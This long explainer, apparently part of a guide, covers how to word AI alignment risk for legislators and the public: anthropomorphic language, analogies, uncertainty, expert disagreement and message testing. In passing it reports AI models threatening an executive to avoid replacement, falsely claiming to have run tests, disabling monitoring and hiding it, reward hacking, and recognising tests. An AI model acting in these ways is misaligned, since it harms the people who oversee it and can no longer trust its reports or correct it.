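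| Common wording | Wording that describes behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model wanted to survive. | When emails in the test said that the model would be replaced, it threatened the executive responsible. |
| The model lied about its work. | The model reported that it had run the tests, but its log shows that it had not. |
| The model knew it was being tested. | The model wrote that the situation was probably a test. |
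| The model schemes against its developers. | In some runs, the model disabled the monitoring software and left this out of its report. |
| Nobody understands how these models think. | Nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind these models. |

The last pair is adapted from an experiment, and the others are untested suggestions. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) edited published articles about language models and recommendation systems into two versions each, one with human-like wording and one without. American volunteers read seven or eight pages of one version. Before and after, they answered questions about who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether people might lose control of AI, whether it will replace workers, how well safety testing works, and whether AI is good for society. The analysis covered 815 people,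 including 97 who read unedited articles about the dangers of AI instead.

The wording made little or no difference. When the researchers combined the two technologies, the evidence favoured "no effect" on 12 of 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other. But the articles about danger lowered readers' opinion of AI's effect on society and their trust in safety testing. An earlier experiment by Inie and colleagues, *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024), tested whether people trust a product more when its description makes it sound human. According to Hou and colleagues, it also found no overall effect.

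These results are evidence against the claim that reading one article with human-like language changes people's beliefs. They are weaker evidence about alignment in particular. For language models alone, the result on losing control was inconclusive. Even the articles about danger did not clearly change answers to that question, so those answers may have been hard to change with any text. The edited articles were also neutral explainers with phrases like "how they think", and an accusation that a model is scheming might have a stronger effect. A single session also can't show the effect of reading such language for years.

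The experiment also didn't measure whether people understood the subject better after reading the plainer version. The best reason to write "its log shows that it had not" is that it tells readers what happened and lets them judge whether to call it a lie. Removing every human verb can make a passage less clear. In one of the edited passages, models that "behave in ways" theory forbids became models that "exhibit patterns" challenging it, which is harder to picture and no more precise. *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies* (2025) cites research that separates "anthropomorphism of convenience", which just avoids technical terms, from a genuine belief that the technology thinks and feels. "The model read the file" is anthropomorphism of convenience, and few readers will draw a false conclusion from it.

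### What an analogy brings with it

An analogy can suggest more false beliefs than a single verb can. In the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, the legal scholar Matthijs Maas collects 55 analogies for AI, from electricity to demons. He argues that analogies can influence policy at five stages: what inventors build, what scholars study, which problems reach the political agenda, which solutions lawmakers consider, and how courts apply the law.

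In one of Maas's examples, the US military came to treat the internet as "cyberspace", a place to fight in like land or sea, which supported the creation of a separate Cyber Command. In another, American courts may have to decide whether a chatbot resembles a search engine. If it does, its developer may have some protection from lawsuits over what it says. Maas also warns that calling AI a "product" leads lawmakers to product-safety rules, which can miss risks that arise during development, such as the break-in at Hugging Face.

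We can't tell from historical cases like these what lawmakers would have done with a different metaphor, and the experimental evidence is mixed. In 2011 the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky reported that people who read about crime as a "beast" were more likely to recommend tougher policing than people who read about it as a "virus". Maas notes that most "virus" readers also preferred law and order, though by a smaller majority. In 2014 Gerard Steen and two colleagues ran four follow-up experiments, adding a version without a metaphor, and found no effect of metaphor, because reading about crime made people keener on enforcement whichever version they saw. Thibodeau and Boroditsky responded in 2015 with new experiments in which the effect reappeared. If metaphors do change people's views on policy, the effect seems to be small and to depend on how researchers test it.

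A speaker therefore shouldn't expect an analogy to win a vote. The choice of analogy still matters, because a listener with no other picture of the technology may use it to answer questions the speaker never considered. Five common analogies each support at least one correct conclusion about alignment and at least one mistaken one.

| Analogy | A correct conclusion | A false conclusion |
|---|---|---|
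| Tool | People decide where to use AI and are responsible for the results. | It does nothing except what its user directs. |
| Genie | A system can satisfy the wording of a request and defeat its purpose. | A carefully worded request solves the problem. |
| Grown organism | Nobody designed each behaviour, so developers have to study what training produced. | It has an instinct to survive, and nobody is to blame for how it turned out. |
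| Nuclear weapons | Rival countries may each build something that all of them would be safer without. | The danger comes only from people who use it deliberately. |
| Aviation | Independent investigation of accidents can make a dangerous technology much safer. | Engineers already know how likely a certified system is to fail. |

Critics of human-like language often prefer "tool". Making Science Public describes a 2025 paper on radiology that argues that calling AI an "assistant" or "ally" lets responsibility drift away from the radiologist, while "tool" keeps it with her. Glessmer (2026), who writes about university teaching, plans to say "AI products", as a reminder that companies sell them for profit. Both arguments concern accountability, and "tool" works well for that, but it is a poor description of the finance director's invoicing agent, which takes many steps that nobody directs.

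The genie analogy helps explain reward hacking, such as when o3 wrote a program that only appeared to be fast. But wishers in stories usually fail because they word their wishes badly, whereas telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference. People also say that "the genie is out of the bottle", which is true only of models whose weights anyone can download.

The comparison with nuclear weapons has a further disadvantage, since it put off several of the people who rejected the CAIS statement on extinction.

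Aviation is probably the best of the five for the legislator's testing bill. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) explains what system safety, the approach behind aviation safety, would add to AI policy. System safety engineers treat safety as a property of a whole system, including the people who operate the machine and the organisation around them. On this view nobody can make a model safe in isolation, just as a good engine isn't enough to make an airline safe. Dobbe also points to the analogy's weak spot, which is that AI lacks the numerical risk estimates and guarantees that other safety-critical industries have, as the first International AI Safety Report concluded in 2025. Another difference is evaluation awareness, since an AI model can recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, which a wing in a wind tunnel cannot do.

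Maas recommends asking which features an analogy emphasises, which it hides, and what other analogies were available. A speaker can share the answers with her audience. The legislator might say, "Independent experts investigate plane crashes, and they should investigate serious AI incidents too. But an AI system may notice that it is being tested, so passing a test is weaker evidence of safety than it would be for a plane."

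Some metaphors are so familiar that speakers no longer notice them. Making Science Public found no academic study of the metaphors in "alignment" or "guardrails". It quotes Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy, on a headline that called for guardrails because AI could be on a dangerous path. He asked whether it wouldn't be better to choose a different path. "Alignment" may remind people of a mechanic straightening a car's wheels, who looks up the correct angles in a manual and finishes in an hour. AI alignment has no such manual and can't be finished that quickly.

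### The FrameWorks research

The most extensive advice on describing AI to the American public comes from the FrameWorks Institute, a Washington nonprofit that studies how people think about social issues and how to change public discussion of them. The institute has little interest in AI takeover. Its March 2026 brief, *Framing the Social Implications of AI*, advises people who campaign against the harm that biased systems do to poor communities and communities of colour.

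The FrameWorks Institute describes four ways of thinking that it considers obstacles. People see technology as innovation and therefore as basically good. They picture AI as the opponent of humanity, which hides the people who build and run it. They regard it as a consumer product that some can afford and others can't. And they blame any harm on individual bad actors, which leaves little reason to regulate the industry. FrameWorks built on interviews described in its *Communicating about the Social Implications of AI* (2021), which predates ChatGPT.

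More than 8,200 people took part in the newer research, according to FrameWorks' methods supplement (2026). Most of them, 7,867 adults, answered one of three online surveys between July 2022 and March 2023. Each read a short message or no message, then answered questions about bias, regulation and how AI works. Staff also interviewed 100 people by video and held six focus groups with 36 participants in total.

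A pilot survey of 250 people compared five definitions. The two that did best amounted to these:

- AI is a computer process for finding patterns in large amounts of data.
- AI can find patterns in large amounts of data, but it isn't aware or conscious in the way that people are.

On average, people understood AI better after reading a definition, and 21% said their understanding had changed. But everyone in the pilot read a definition, so some of the improvement could have come from answering the same questions twice. FrameWorks also found that a definition alone was not enough to show people that AI can be biased.

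For that, it recommends explaining that the data come from a biased society and that people are involved at every stage, from choosing the data to interpreting the results. In the surveys, describing this human involvement made people less likely to believe that AI can function without humans.

FrameWorks tried at least eight metaphors, including steroids, a telescope, a rigged game and a paper shredder. It recommends saying that AI "echoes" or "amplifies" the biases in its data. The echo metaphor improved people's understanding that AI can cause harm when the message also mentioned who holds power in society. The amplifier metaphor made people less inclined to see AI as objective and accurate. FrameWorks also advises campaigners to present AI as an issue of power and social justice, with concrete examples from policing, child welfare and health care.

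The surveys compared people who saw a message with people who saw none and measured their opinions straight afterwards, so they can't show that any effect lasted. FrameWorks tested a dozen messages in the second survey alone, each against several outcomes, so some differences would appear by chance. The sample messages also need checking before anyone reuses them. According to the health care message, insurers' systems label patients who spend little as high risk and deny them treatment. In the best-known study of such a system, from 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found nearly the reverse. The health system had spent less on Black patients, so the algorithm rated them as healthier than equally sick white patients and selected fewer of them for extra help.

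An echo returns only what went into it, so the analogy suits bias in data but not alignment problems such as reward hacking, where training rewards behaviour that nobody intended.

FrameWorks counts it as a success that its second definition made people less afraid of an AI takeover. Some participants had argued that AI thinks for itself and could one day take over. They were "seemingly reassured" to read that it has no consciousness, and began to discuss it as "a technology that humans can control." This evidence comes from the focus groups and interviews, not from the large surveys.

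FrameWorks wants this change because it considers the fear a misconception that comes from confusing AI with human intelligence, and it calls concerns about a takeover "unrealized" and "dystopian". It also argues that people who see AI as an outside force overlook the companies and officials who make decisions about it. With the fear in the background, participants could concentrate on what they might change, such as the data a police department uses. This is a sensible aim for a campaign about bias, but experiments that compare risk messages can show better than a focus group whether fear of a takeover crowds out concern about such harms.

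The claim about control is partly accurate. Developers choose the data and the training, companies choose what to release, and a legislature can restrict both. As of late 2025, Bengio and colleagues also didn't think AI systems could escape human control permanently. But alignment researchers usually use "control" more narrowly, to mean that developers can make a system do what they intend and stop it when it doesn't. In that sense, OpenAI lost control of its agents in July 2026.

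The reassurance also rests on a poor argument, because a system doesn't need to be conscious to get out of control. In 1988 a student named Robert Morris released a small program that copied itself from computer to computer. It spread much faster than he had planned and disabled thousands of machines, and nobody thinks it was conscious. The usual arguments for catastrophic risk depend on what a system can do and what goals it pursues. A participant who stopped worrying because AI has no feelings had rejected an idea from films and may never have heard these arguments.

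The definition is also dated. "Identifying patterns in large amounts of data" was a fair short description for a survey in 2022, and FrameWorks acknowledges that it leaves out technical detail. A legislator who knew nothing else about AI would not guess from it that a system could send emails, run code or break into a server.

Alignment researchers and campaigners against AI bias could both accept a description like this: "AI systems are computer programs that people train on large amounts of data, and many can now take actions on their own. People choose the data, the training and the uses, and lawmakers can set rules for all of them. But training can produce behaviour that nobody intended, and developers cannot yet reliably prevent it." This keeps the human involvement that FrameWorks found helpful. Nobody has tested whether the last sentence would bring back the helplessness that FrameWorks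 was trying to remove.

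## Stating uncertainty and expert disagreement

A legislator who hears that developers cannot yet reliably prevent unintended behaviour will probably ask how capable today's systems are, how soon they could become dangerous, and whether experts agree. If the answer is "it's uncertain" each time, the legislator may conclude that nobody knows anything. The three answers are uncertain for different reasons, so a writer should state each differently.

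Researchers can reduce uncertainty about what a model can do today by measuring more. Even perfect measurements wouldn't settle what AI will do in 2030, because that also depends on future events such as investment and new discoveries. Experts who see the same measurements can still disagree because they make different assumptions or know different research. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) gives an example of each.

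| What is uncertain | What to state | Example, adapted from Bengio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A measurement | An estimate and its range | Training methods become about 3 times as efficient each year, but the true figure could be anywhere from 2 to 6. |
| The future | A probability, a date or period, and any condition | AI forecasting experts gave a 20% chance that six years' worth of AI progress would soon take only two. General forecasters with strong records gave 8%. |
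| A dispute | Who holds which view, and why | Economists disagree about job losses, partly because they make different assumptions about whether AI will eventually do nearly every task more cheaply than people. |

Leaving out an estimate's range can matter a great deal when the quantity compounds. If training becomes 3 times as efficient every year, it will be 243 times as efficient after five years. If it becomes 2 times as efficient every year, the result is 32, and at 6 times it is almost 7,800. A legislator who wants to regulate models by the computing power used to train them would need to know how uncertain the estimate is.

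### What readers hear in "likely"

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, uses calibrated language, in which certain words stand for fixed ranges of probability. "Likely" means at least 66%, and "very likely" means at least 90%.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "very likely" to mean a probability greater than 90%, but many readers take it to mean less. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), Budescu, Broomell and Por asked 223 volunteers to read sentences from the panel's 2007 report and say what probability each one conveyed. The volunteers differed widely, and their answers were generally closer to 50% than the panel intended. Giving them the panel's definitions helped less than putting the numbers in the sentence itself, as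 in "very likely (greater than 90%)". In 2014, Budescu and colleagues reported similar results from 24 countries and 17 languages.

A writer on alignment should put a number next to a probability word such as "likely" when somebody has estimated that number. If a researcher wrote "likely" without defining it, adding "at least 66%" would invent a finding. The writer can instead ask the researcher for a number, or keep the word and say that it is a judgement.

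Some communicators leave out uncertainty because they fear that admitting it will lose them the audience's trust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Some participants read a figure, such as one on unemployment or migration, with no mention of uncertainty. Others also saw a numerical range, or a statement in words that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figure and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was in words.

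These experiments concerned measurements of the present, so they don't show how people react to forecasts or disputes. Gustafson and Rice (2020) reviewed experiments on several kinds of uncertainty in science communication and found that error ranges and probabilities rarely did harm, whereas reports of disagreement among experts often had negative effects on audiences. Someone briefing a committee can therefore give METR's range of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 with little risk. Telling the committee that experts disagree about catastrophe may do more harm, but if the briefing leaves this out, members are likely to hear from the other side anyway and wonder why it was omitted.

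### Why AI experts disagree about catastrophe

Estimates of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, often called "P(doom)", range from 99% (computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy) to less than 1% (AI pioneer Yann LeCun). *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) investigates the reasons for such differences through a survey of 111 AI researchers, engineers and graduate students, who rated their familiarity with several concepts and their agreement with nine statements about AI.

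Field found two clusters of opinion among experts. Some saw AI as a tool that people can control. They tended to agree that future systems won't have goals of their own, that people can always turn off a system that behaves badly, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. Others saw advanced AI as an agent that people may not be able to control and expected it to develop a drive to preserve itself.

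Many of the experts knew little about alignment research.

| Concept | Experts who had never heard of it or had only heard of it |
|---|---|
| The alignment problem | 33% |
| Scalable oversight: ways to supervise AI systems as they become more capable than people | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence: the tendency of agents with different goals to pursue the same subgoals, such as self-preservation | 63% |
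| Coherent extrapolated volition: a proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77% |

These figures look less damning given that 41% of the same experts were just as unfamiliar with Markov random fields, a statistical method used in machine learning and taught in standard courses. AI is a large field, and few people know all of it.

In the survey's abstract, Field writes that only 21% of the experts "had heard of" instrumental convergence, but the detailed results show that 21% was the share who knew it well or fairly well. A journalist who relied on the abstract would make the experts look more ignorant than they were.

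Experts who knew alignment concepts worried more. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with its premises. That is possible, but people who already worry about AI also have more reason to read about alignment. The links were also weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief.

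Field also ran a small experiment in which participants read one of four passages and then rated the nine statements again. One passage was by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher who worries about alignment, and another was a magazine article that didn't mention catastrophe. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough for Field to conclude that the reading had any effect. The result offers little support for the hope that the right article will persuade a sceptical expert. More thorough reading might still change minds, since a short passage can't teach someone a research field.

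The sample limits what anyone can conclude. Field emailed 1,090 people, and about one in ten responded. People interested in AI safety may have been more willing to answer. Only 87 participants reached the last third of the survey. Safety researchers made up 9% of the respondents, so their averages come from about ten people at most, and most of them had taken part in the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey. A writer could say that most of the 111 experts in one survey knew little or nothing about instrumental convergence, but it would be wrong to write that 63% of AI experts don't understand it.

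Even with these limits, the survey gives a legislator good reason to expect more from an adviser than a career in AI. A professor who has spent twenty years on image recognition may never have studied how a model behaves when it detects that it is being tested. The legislator could ask what alignment research the adviser has read, and which result is hardest to reconcile with the adviser's own view.

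But if she chooses panelists only by how many alignment terms they know, she could end up with a panel that agrees because people who know those terms tend to be worried. Field also found that the most concerned experts knew slightly less about practical machine learning. She would do better to invite an alignment researcher and an experienced engineer, and ask each to explain the other's position until the other accepts the description.

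### How two international documents word agreement

Policymakers who want more than one or two advisers' opinions often turn to documents that many experts wrote together. Two of the most prominent on AI safety are the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and the 2026 Singapore Consensus.

Bengio and colleagues often write that "experts disagree", and the phrase is most useful when they add the reason. For example, they write that researchers disagree about how quickly businesses will adopt AI because some point to its rapid uptake in certain sectors, while others think organisations and regulators need years to adapt, however capable the technology is. They also explain why this matters to policymakers, since rules designed for rapid adoption may come too early and rules that assume slow adoption may be too weak. By contrast, when they discuss loss of control, they write that experts do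 not agree on exactly which capabilities an AI system would need to cause it. A reader can't tell from this who holds which view, or whether the differences are large.

Bengio and colleagues describe the future using four scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues at its recent pace or accelerates by 2030. They call all four "plausible" and don't attach probabilities. Leaving out probabilities is reasonable if nobody has a sound basis for them, but "plausible" could mean 5% or 60%. Although nobody has claimed that the scenarios are equally likely, a reader may well assume that each has a one-in-four chance.

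According to its disclaimer, the document doesn't necessarily represent the views of any individual contributor, including Bengio, who chaired the work. In an interview for Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, he argued more directly that "we can't be in total denial about those risks" now that empirical evidence is starting to appear. A speaker can quote this as the opinion of a leading researcher, but not as the finding of 100 experts.

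The Singapore Consensus covers a narrower subject, the technical research that AI safety needs most. Its contributors report a high level of agreement on priorities, but say that not all of them agree on how to rank the research goals. They have therefore agreed on a list of worthwhile projects, but a minister who could fund only a third of them would have to choose without a consensus to rely on.

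The contributors are less precise when they write about the future. They warn that a major AI-assisted biological attack "may be possible within months or years". No event could show this to be wrong, because an attack can be possible without happening and "years" sets no deadline. The warning may be justified, but a health minister can't tell from it whether to prepare this year or this decade. A forecast of the chance of such an attack by a stated date would help her more, and people could check it later.

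When both documents make the same point, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent groups of experts, because the groups behind them overlap. Bengio and three senior advisers on his report, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, were on the steering committee in Singapore. The Singapore contributors also drew on his report when they wrote their own.

### Could a conference produce a consensus?

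In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) argues that the most important gap is the lack of a process through which AI scientists could work towards agreement on policy questions. He knew of no established process when he wrote, and he argues that neither reports nor summits fill the gap. Many researchers produce evidence, and he considers Bengio's series of reports the best summary of it. He proposes that NeurIPS, the field's leading conference, lead the work of building consensus. More than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024, and he thinks its reputation would carry weight with governments.

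His model is the IPCC. Governments and organisations nominate experts, and the panel assigns them to working groups by expertise. They try to agree by discussing the evidence rather than voting. Where they can't agree, they use calibrated language and can record alternative interpretations. NeurIPS could start smaller, with a standing working group, a special category of papers, and debates with surveys before and after the conference.

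Bommasani suggests starting with technical questions that are holding up policy, such as how lawmakers should decide which models a rule covers. President Biden's executive order on AI required developers to report safety tests for models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Some researchers think such thresholds work if governments design them well, some consider computing power a poor proxy for risk, and others would use it only alongside other measures.

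He expects some people to object that a scientific conference should stay out of policy, and replies that NeurIPS already accepts papers on policy. He expects others to object that AI researchers disagree too much. He responds that climate scientists also disagreed vehemently before the IPCC brought them to a consensus, and that people who disagree about a risk can still agree on how to measure it.

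Most of the people Field invited to take his survey had written papers for NeurIPS, and many of those who answered barely knew the main ideas of alignment research. If the conference surveyed everyone who attended, its "scientific consensus" on alignment would mostly reflect the views of people who work on something else. If it asked only specialists, the choice of specialists could decide the result. On a scale from 1 to 5, safety researchers in the survey gave an average of 1.3 to the statement that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, while other academics gave it 2.9.

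Consensus documents can also hide minority views. Bommasani acknowledges this criticism of the IPCC, which Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues made in *The Limits of Consensus* (2007). IPCC authors tend to focus on expected outcomes with numerical estimates because those are easier to agree on. In 2007 the IPCC projected that seas would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century, but the range left out a possible rapid acceleration in the flow of ice into the sea, which scientists couldn't yet model well. A town planner who saw only the range might have built a sea wall too low.

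Alignment is especially vulnerable to this problem because, as Bommasani notes, AI experts disagree most about extreme risks. A document limited to what everyone accepts would leave out the risks that a legislator may most need to consider. It could instead include the minority's position, its reasons and the number of people who hold it.

### Why consensus messaging doesn't fit

Climate campaigners often tell people that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming, a technique called consensus messaging. Većkalov and colleagues tested it on more than 10,000 people in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024). The message corrected people's underestimates of the agreement and slightly strengthened their belief in climate change, but didn't directly increase their support for public action.

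The technique depends on a consensus, and AI experts don't have one on catastrophic risk. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. These figures add up to 120%, so at least 20% of the experts agreed with both statements. A campaigner who turned the 77% into "experts agree that AI threatens humanity" would be counting experts who think the threat is overstated.

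The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction doesn't give the missing figure either. Its signatories include some of the most respected researchers in AI, which is a good reason to take the warning seriously. But they chose to sign, and the list doesn't show how many other researchers would have refused.

An explainer can still report agreement on narrower points. For example, only 17% of Field's respondents thought that safety work often slows progress and wastes time. This figure would be useful to a legislator who has heard that AI experts regard safety research as a distraction.

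### An honest paragraph on AI timelines

Forecasts of when AI will match or surpass people are hard to report accurately because they involve all three kinds of uncertainty: imperfect measurements of what AI can do, assumptions about the future, and disagreement among forecasters. Forecasters also often use the same name for different events.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports the results of a panel survey run in April and May by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events. Here, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming this happens, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, who are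 generalists with strong forecasting records.

Summaries can easily leave out the condition that the panel recognises AGI this century. "Experts see a 50% chance of AGI by 2050", for example, ignores the 20% chance that it won't. The 50% applies only to the remaining 80%, so the panel's answers imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050. The figure is approximate because medians from two separate questions don't combine exactly.

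The AI Futures Project is a research group best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI rapidly takes over its own development. One event it forecasts is the automation of all programming at a leading AI company, which could happen long before AI outperforms lawyers and accountants. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimated that the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months.

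Uncertainty about a measurement carries over into forecasts based on it. If METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is correct and the time horizon doubles every four months, the horizon would reach a working month, about 167 hours, in around 15 months. If the true starting point were 5.3 hours, this would take about 20 months, and if it were 66 hours, about five. The uncertainty in the measurement alone therefore moves the date by more than a year, even assuming that the doubling continues at the same rate.

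An honest paragraph for a general reader might be:

Experts disagree about when AI could do most office work better than people. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel about AI that would be better than a top professional in every mainly non-physical job. The typical expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such AI existed before 2100. Assuming that happens, the middle estimate for the date was 2050, or 2047 among skilled general forecasters. The AI Futures Project forecasts a narrower achievement, AI taking over programming at leading AI companies, and expects it well before then. In April it estimated that the length of the tasks AI can complete was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months, though nobody knows how long that will continue.

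The paragraph avoids the term "AGI" because readers may define it differently. It calls the programming forecast "narrower" so that readers don't think the two groups answered the same question. With more space, the writer should cover the forecasters' record. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that experts gave a 50% chance that AI models would solve 55% of the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, by 2027. In September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the benchmark's hardest tier. One surprise can't show that a group forecasts badly, but the Forecasting Research Institute itself has said that the median expert appears to be substantially underestimating progress.

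### False balance and false precision

A radio producer covering AGI timelines could invite one guest who expects AGI in 2027 and another who thinks it will never arrive. This would be false balance, which gives two positions equal weight regardless of the evidence or the number of experts behind each. *Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) found that just over half of the sampled articles from leading American newspapers gave roughly equal attention to human and natural causes of global warming, even though scientists overwhelmingly blamed humans.

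On AI timelines, the two guests would also leave out the views between theirs, including that of the median expert on the institute's panel, who thinks AGI is probable this century but not imminent. The producer could begin with the panel's results and then ask each guest why they disagree with the panel. She should also separate what is disputed from what isn't. Experts disagree about whether AI will escape human control, but researchers have repeatedly recorded models recognising that they were being tested, so a debate on whether this happens would mislead listeners.

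False precision makes an estimate look more exact than the evidence allows. Someone who averaged one group's forecast of 2027 with another's of 2050 and announced that "AGI is expected in 2038" would be giving a date that neither group forecast, for an event that neither defined. A single figure for P(doom) has the same problem unless the speaker says what counts as doom, by when it would happen, and how they arrived at the number.

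Even a careful procedure can produce misleading probabilities. Barrett and colleagues wanted a more transparent way to assign probabilities to the parts of a safety case, so they had language models play a panel of experts who revise their estimates. They suggest that this makes the estimates easier to reproduce. But a panel could consistently give the same wrong estimate, such as 93%, and readers may mistake that consistency for accuracy.

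Barrett and colleagues also distinguish a claim from the confidence it deserves, using the example of a weather forecast. A forecaster may predict a sunny day and have a record of being right 19 times out of 20 when she does. Similarly, a developer can make a strong claim, such as "this model poses no cyber risk", and admit low confidence in it, or make a weaker claim about the chance of harm above a certain size with more confidence. A legislator who receives only one number should ask whether it describes the danger or the developer's confidence in its own argument.

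## Testing messages for understanding and persuasion

Even when a writer reports a forecast with its full range and conditions, she can't know what readers will take from it without showing the text to some of them and measuring what changes. Researchers have tested messages about AI risk this way, but have measured very different things. Some asked people how worried they were afterwards and others asked which message they found most compelling, but few checked whether people had understood the message.

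### Four things a message can change

Suppose the legislator wants a leaflet about her bill to require safety tests before release. The leaflet could change what readers know, how worried they are, which policies they support or what they do, and measuring each of these requires a separate question.

| Outcome | A question that measures it |
|---|---|
| Comprehension | A company announces that its model passed a safety test. In your own words, what does this tell you about how the model will behave in use? |
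| Concern | How likely is it that developers will lose control of an AI system in the next ten years? |
| Policy support | Would you support a law that requires independent tests before release, even if new products arrived a few months later? |
| Action | Here is a link for writing to your representative. (The researchers count who sends a message.) |

A message can have a large effect on one outcome and almost none on another. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read a short text about how AI helps the environment, one about how it harms the environment, or nothing. The negative text lowered people's opinion of AI's environmental impact by 29 points on a scale from −100 to 100, but raised their support for regulating AI companies by only 5 points on a scale of the same length.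 The text made no clear difference to whether they preferred an AI-enabled thermostat to an ordinary one.

Even the 5 points are uncertain. The team's preregistered test covered only a change in the predicted direction, and on that test the result was significant at the usual 5% level. It would have narrowly missed that level on a test for a change in either direction.

Both texts also made people feel less informed about AI and the environment, by about 4 or 5 points out of 100. These are self-ratings, so the drop doesn't mean they knew less.

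Researchers in other fields have found that a message's effect on attitudes does not always match its effect on behaviour, according to *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026). The study therefore measured both behaviour, such as donating a bonus payment, and people's opinions of a petition and the organisation sponsoring it. Conversations with an AI had sizeable effects on the behaviour. A campaigner who measures only opinions can't tell whether a message changes what people do.

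### Why informing and persuading need different tests

A question about understanding has a right answer, whereas a test of persuasion only measures how far people moved in the direction the writer wanted. For example, 100 people might read an accurate account of the break-in at Hugging Face. Twenty who had believed that AI was already beyond anyone's control become less worried, and twenty who had believed that AI could only answer questions become more worried by the same amount. Average concern doesn't change, so a test of whether the account raised concern would count it as a failure, even though forty people now have a more accurate picture. A false report that the agents were still at large would probably score much better on that test.

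Knowledge questions can be simple. In University of Wisconsin–Madison's *AI Topline 1* (2026), a survey of Americans, 66% knew that AI can give a wrong answer even when asked for a fact, 74% knew that a definitive answer might still be wrong, and 68% knew that AI can make things up even when connected to the internet. These items cover nearly the same fact but produced different results, so a test of comprehension should include several. In the same survey, around 85% of Republicans, Democrats and independents alike considered AI at least somewhat risky for society, a larger share than knew that it can give wrong answers, one of its best-known faults.

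Informing people can also persuade them. In *Just the Facts* (2026), researchers had an AI discuss conspiracy theories with participants. When they told it only to provide relevant facts and counterarguments, belief fell by about 12 points, which was not detectably different from the result when they told it to persuade. When they told it to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterarguments, the effect was about 7 points smaller than when they simply told it to persuade. A version told to be brief used half as many words and did about as well, which is encouraging for one-page briefings.

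Even a writer who only wants to inform should therefore measure readers' opinions, because an accurate text may change them unintentionally. But a change in opinion doesn't show that readers are well informed. In that experiment the facts mostly supported one side, because evidence contradicts most conspiracy theories. The evidence on catastrophic AI risk is more mixed, so a writer could persuade readers with accurate facts that all support her side and leave them poorly informed. Only a comprehension test that covered the other side's facts would reveal this.

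### Whether extinction warnings distract from present harms

Some critics of extinction warnings argue that they distract from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and deepfakes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and 1,500 of them British. People in the main groups each saw five headlines, with the articles' opening lines, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. A control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone the same across topics.

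Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they also raised ratings of AI's capability to cause those harms.

One result in the second experiment did suggest that reading about extinction distracts people from immediate harms. Those who had read about it rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference was just short of statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests, and there was no such drop in the larger third experiment. The correction was necessary because the researchers had registered 69 hypotheses. Even if all of them were false, a 5% threshold would produce three or four apparent discoveries by chance.

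The researchers also had to fix a question that mixed two judgements. In the first experiment, they asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" a problem. Later they asked separately about AI's capability, the likelihood of each outcome within ten years, and how significant its impact would be. People considered immediate harms much more likely than existential ones, but expected the impact of both to be about equally serious. The headline of the University of Zurich's press release about the research, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, covers only the difference in likelihood.

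The experiments are good evidence against a simple version of the distraction claim, in which a person who starts to worry about extinction stops worrying about bias. They are weaker evidence about institutions, because funders and committees have to divide limited money and time between problems, while a reader can worry about both at once. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* notes that the findings leave open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. Surveys of newspaper readers can't measure those effects, but researchers could study them by counting grants and hearings.

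### Which message people prefer

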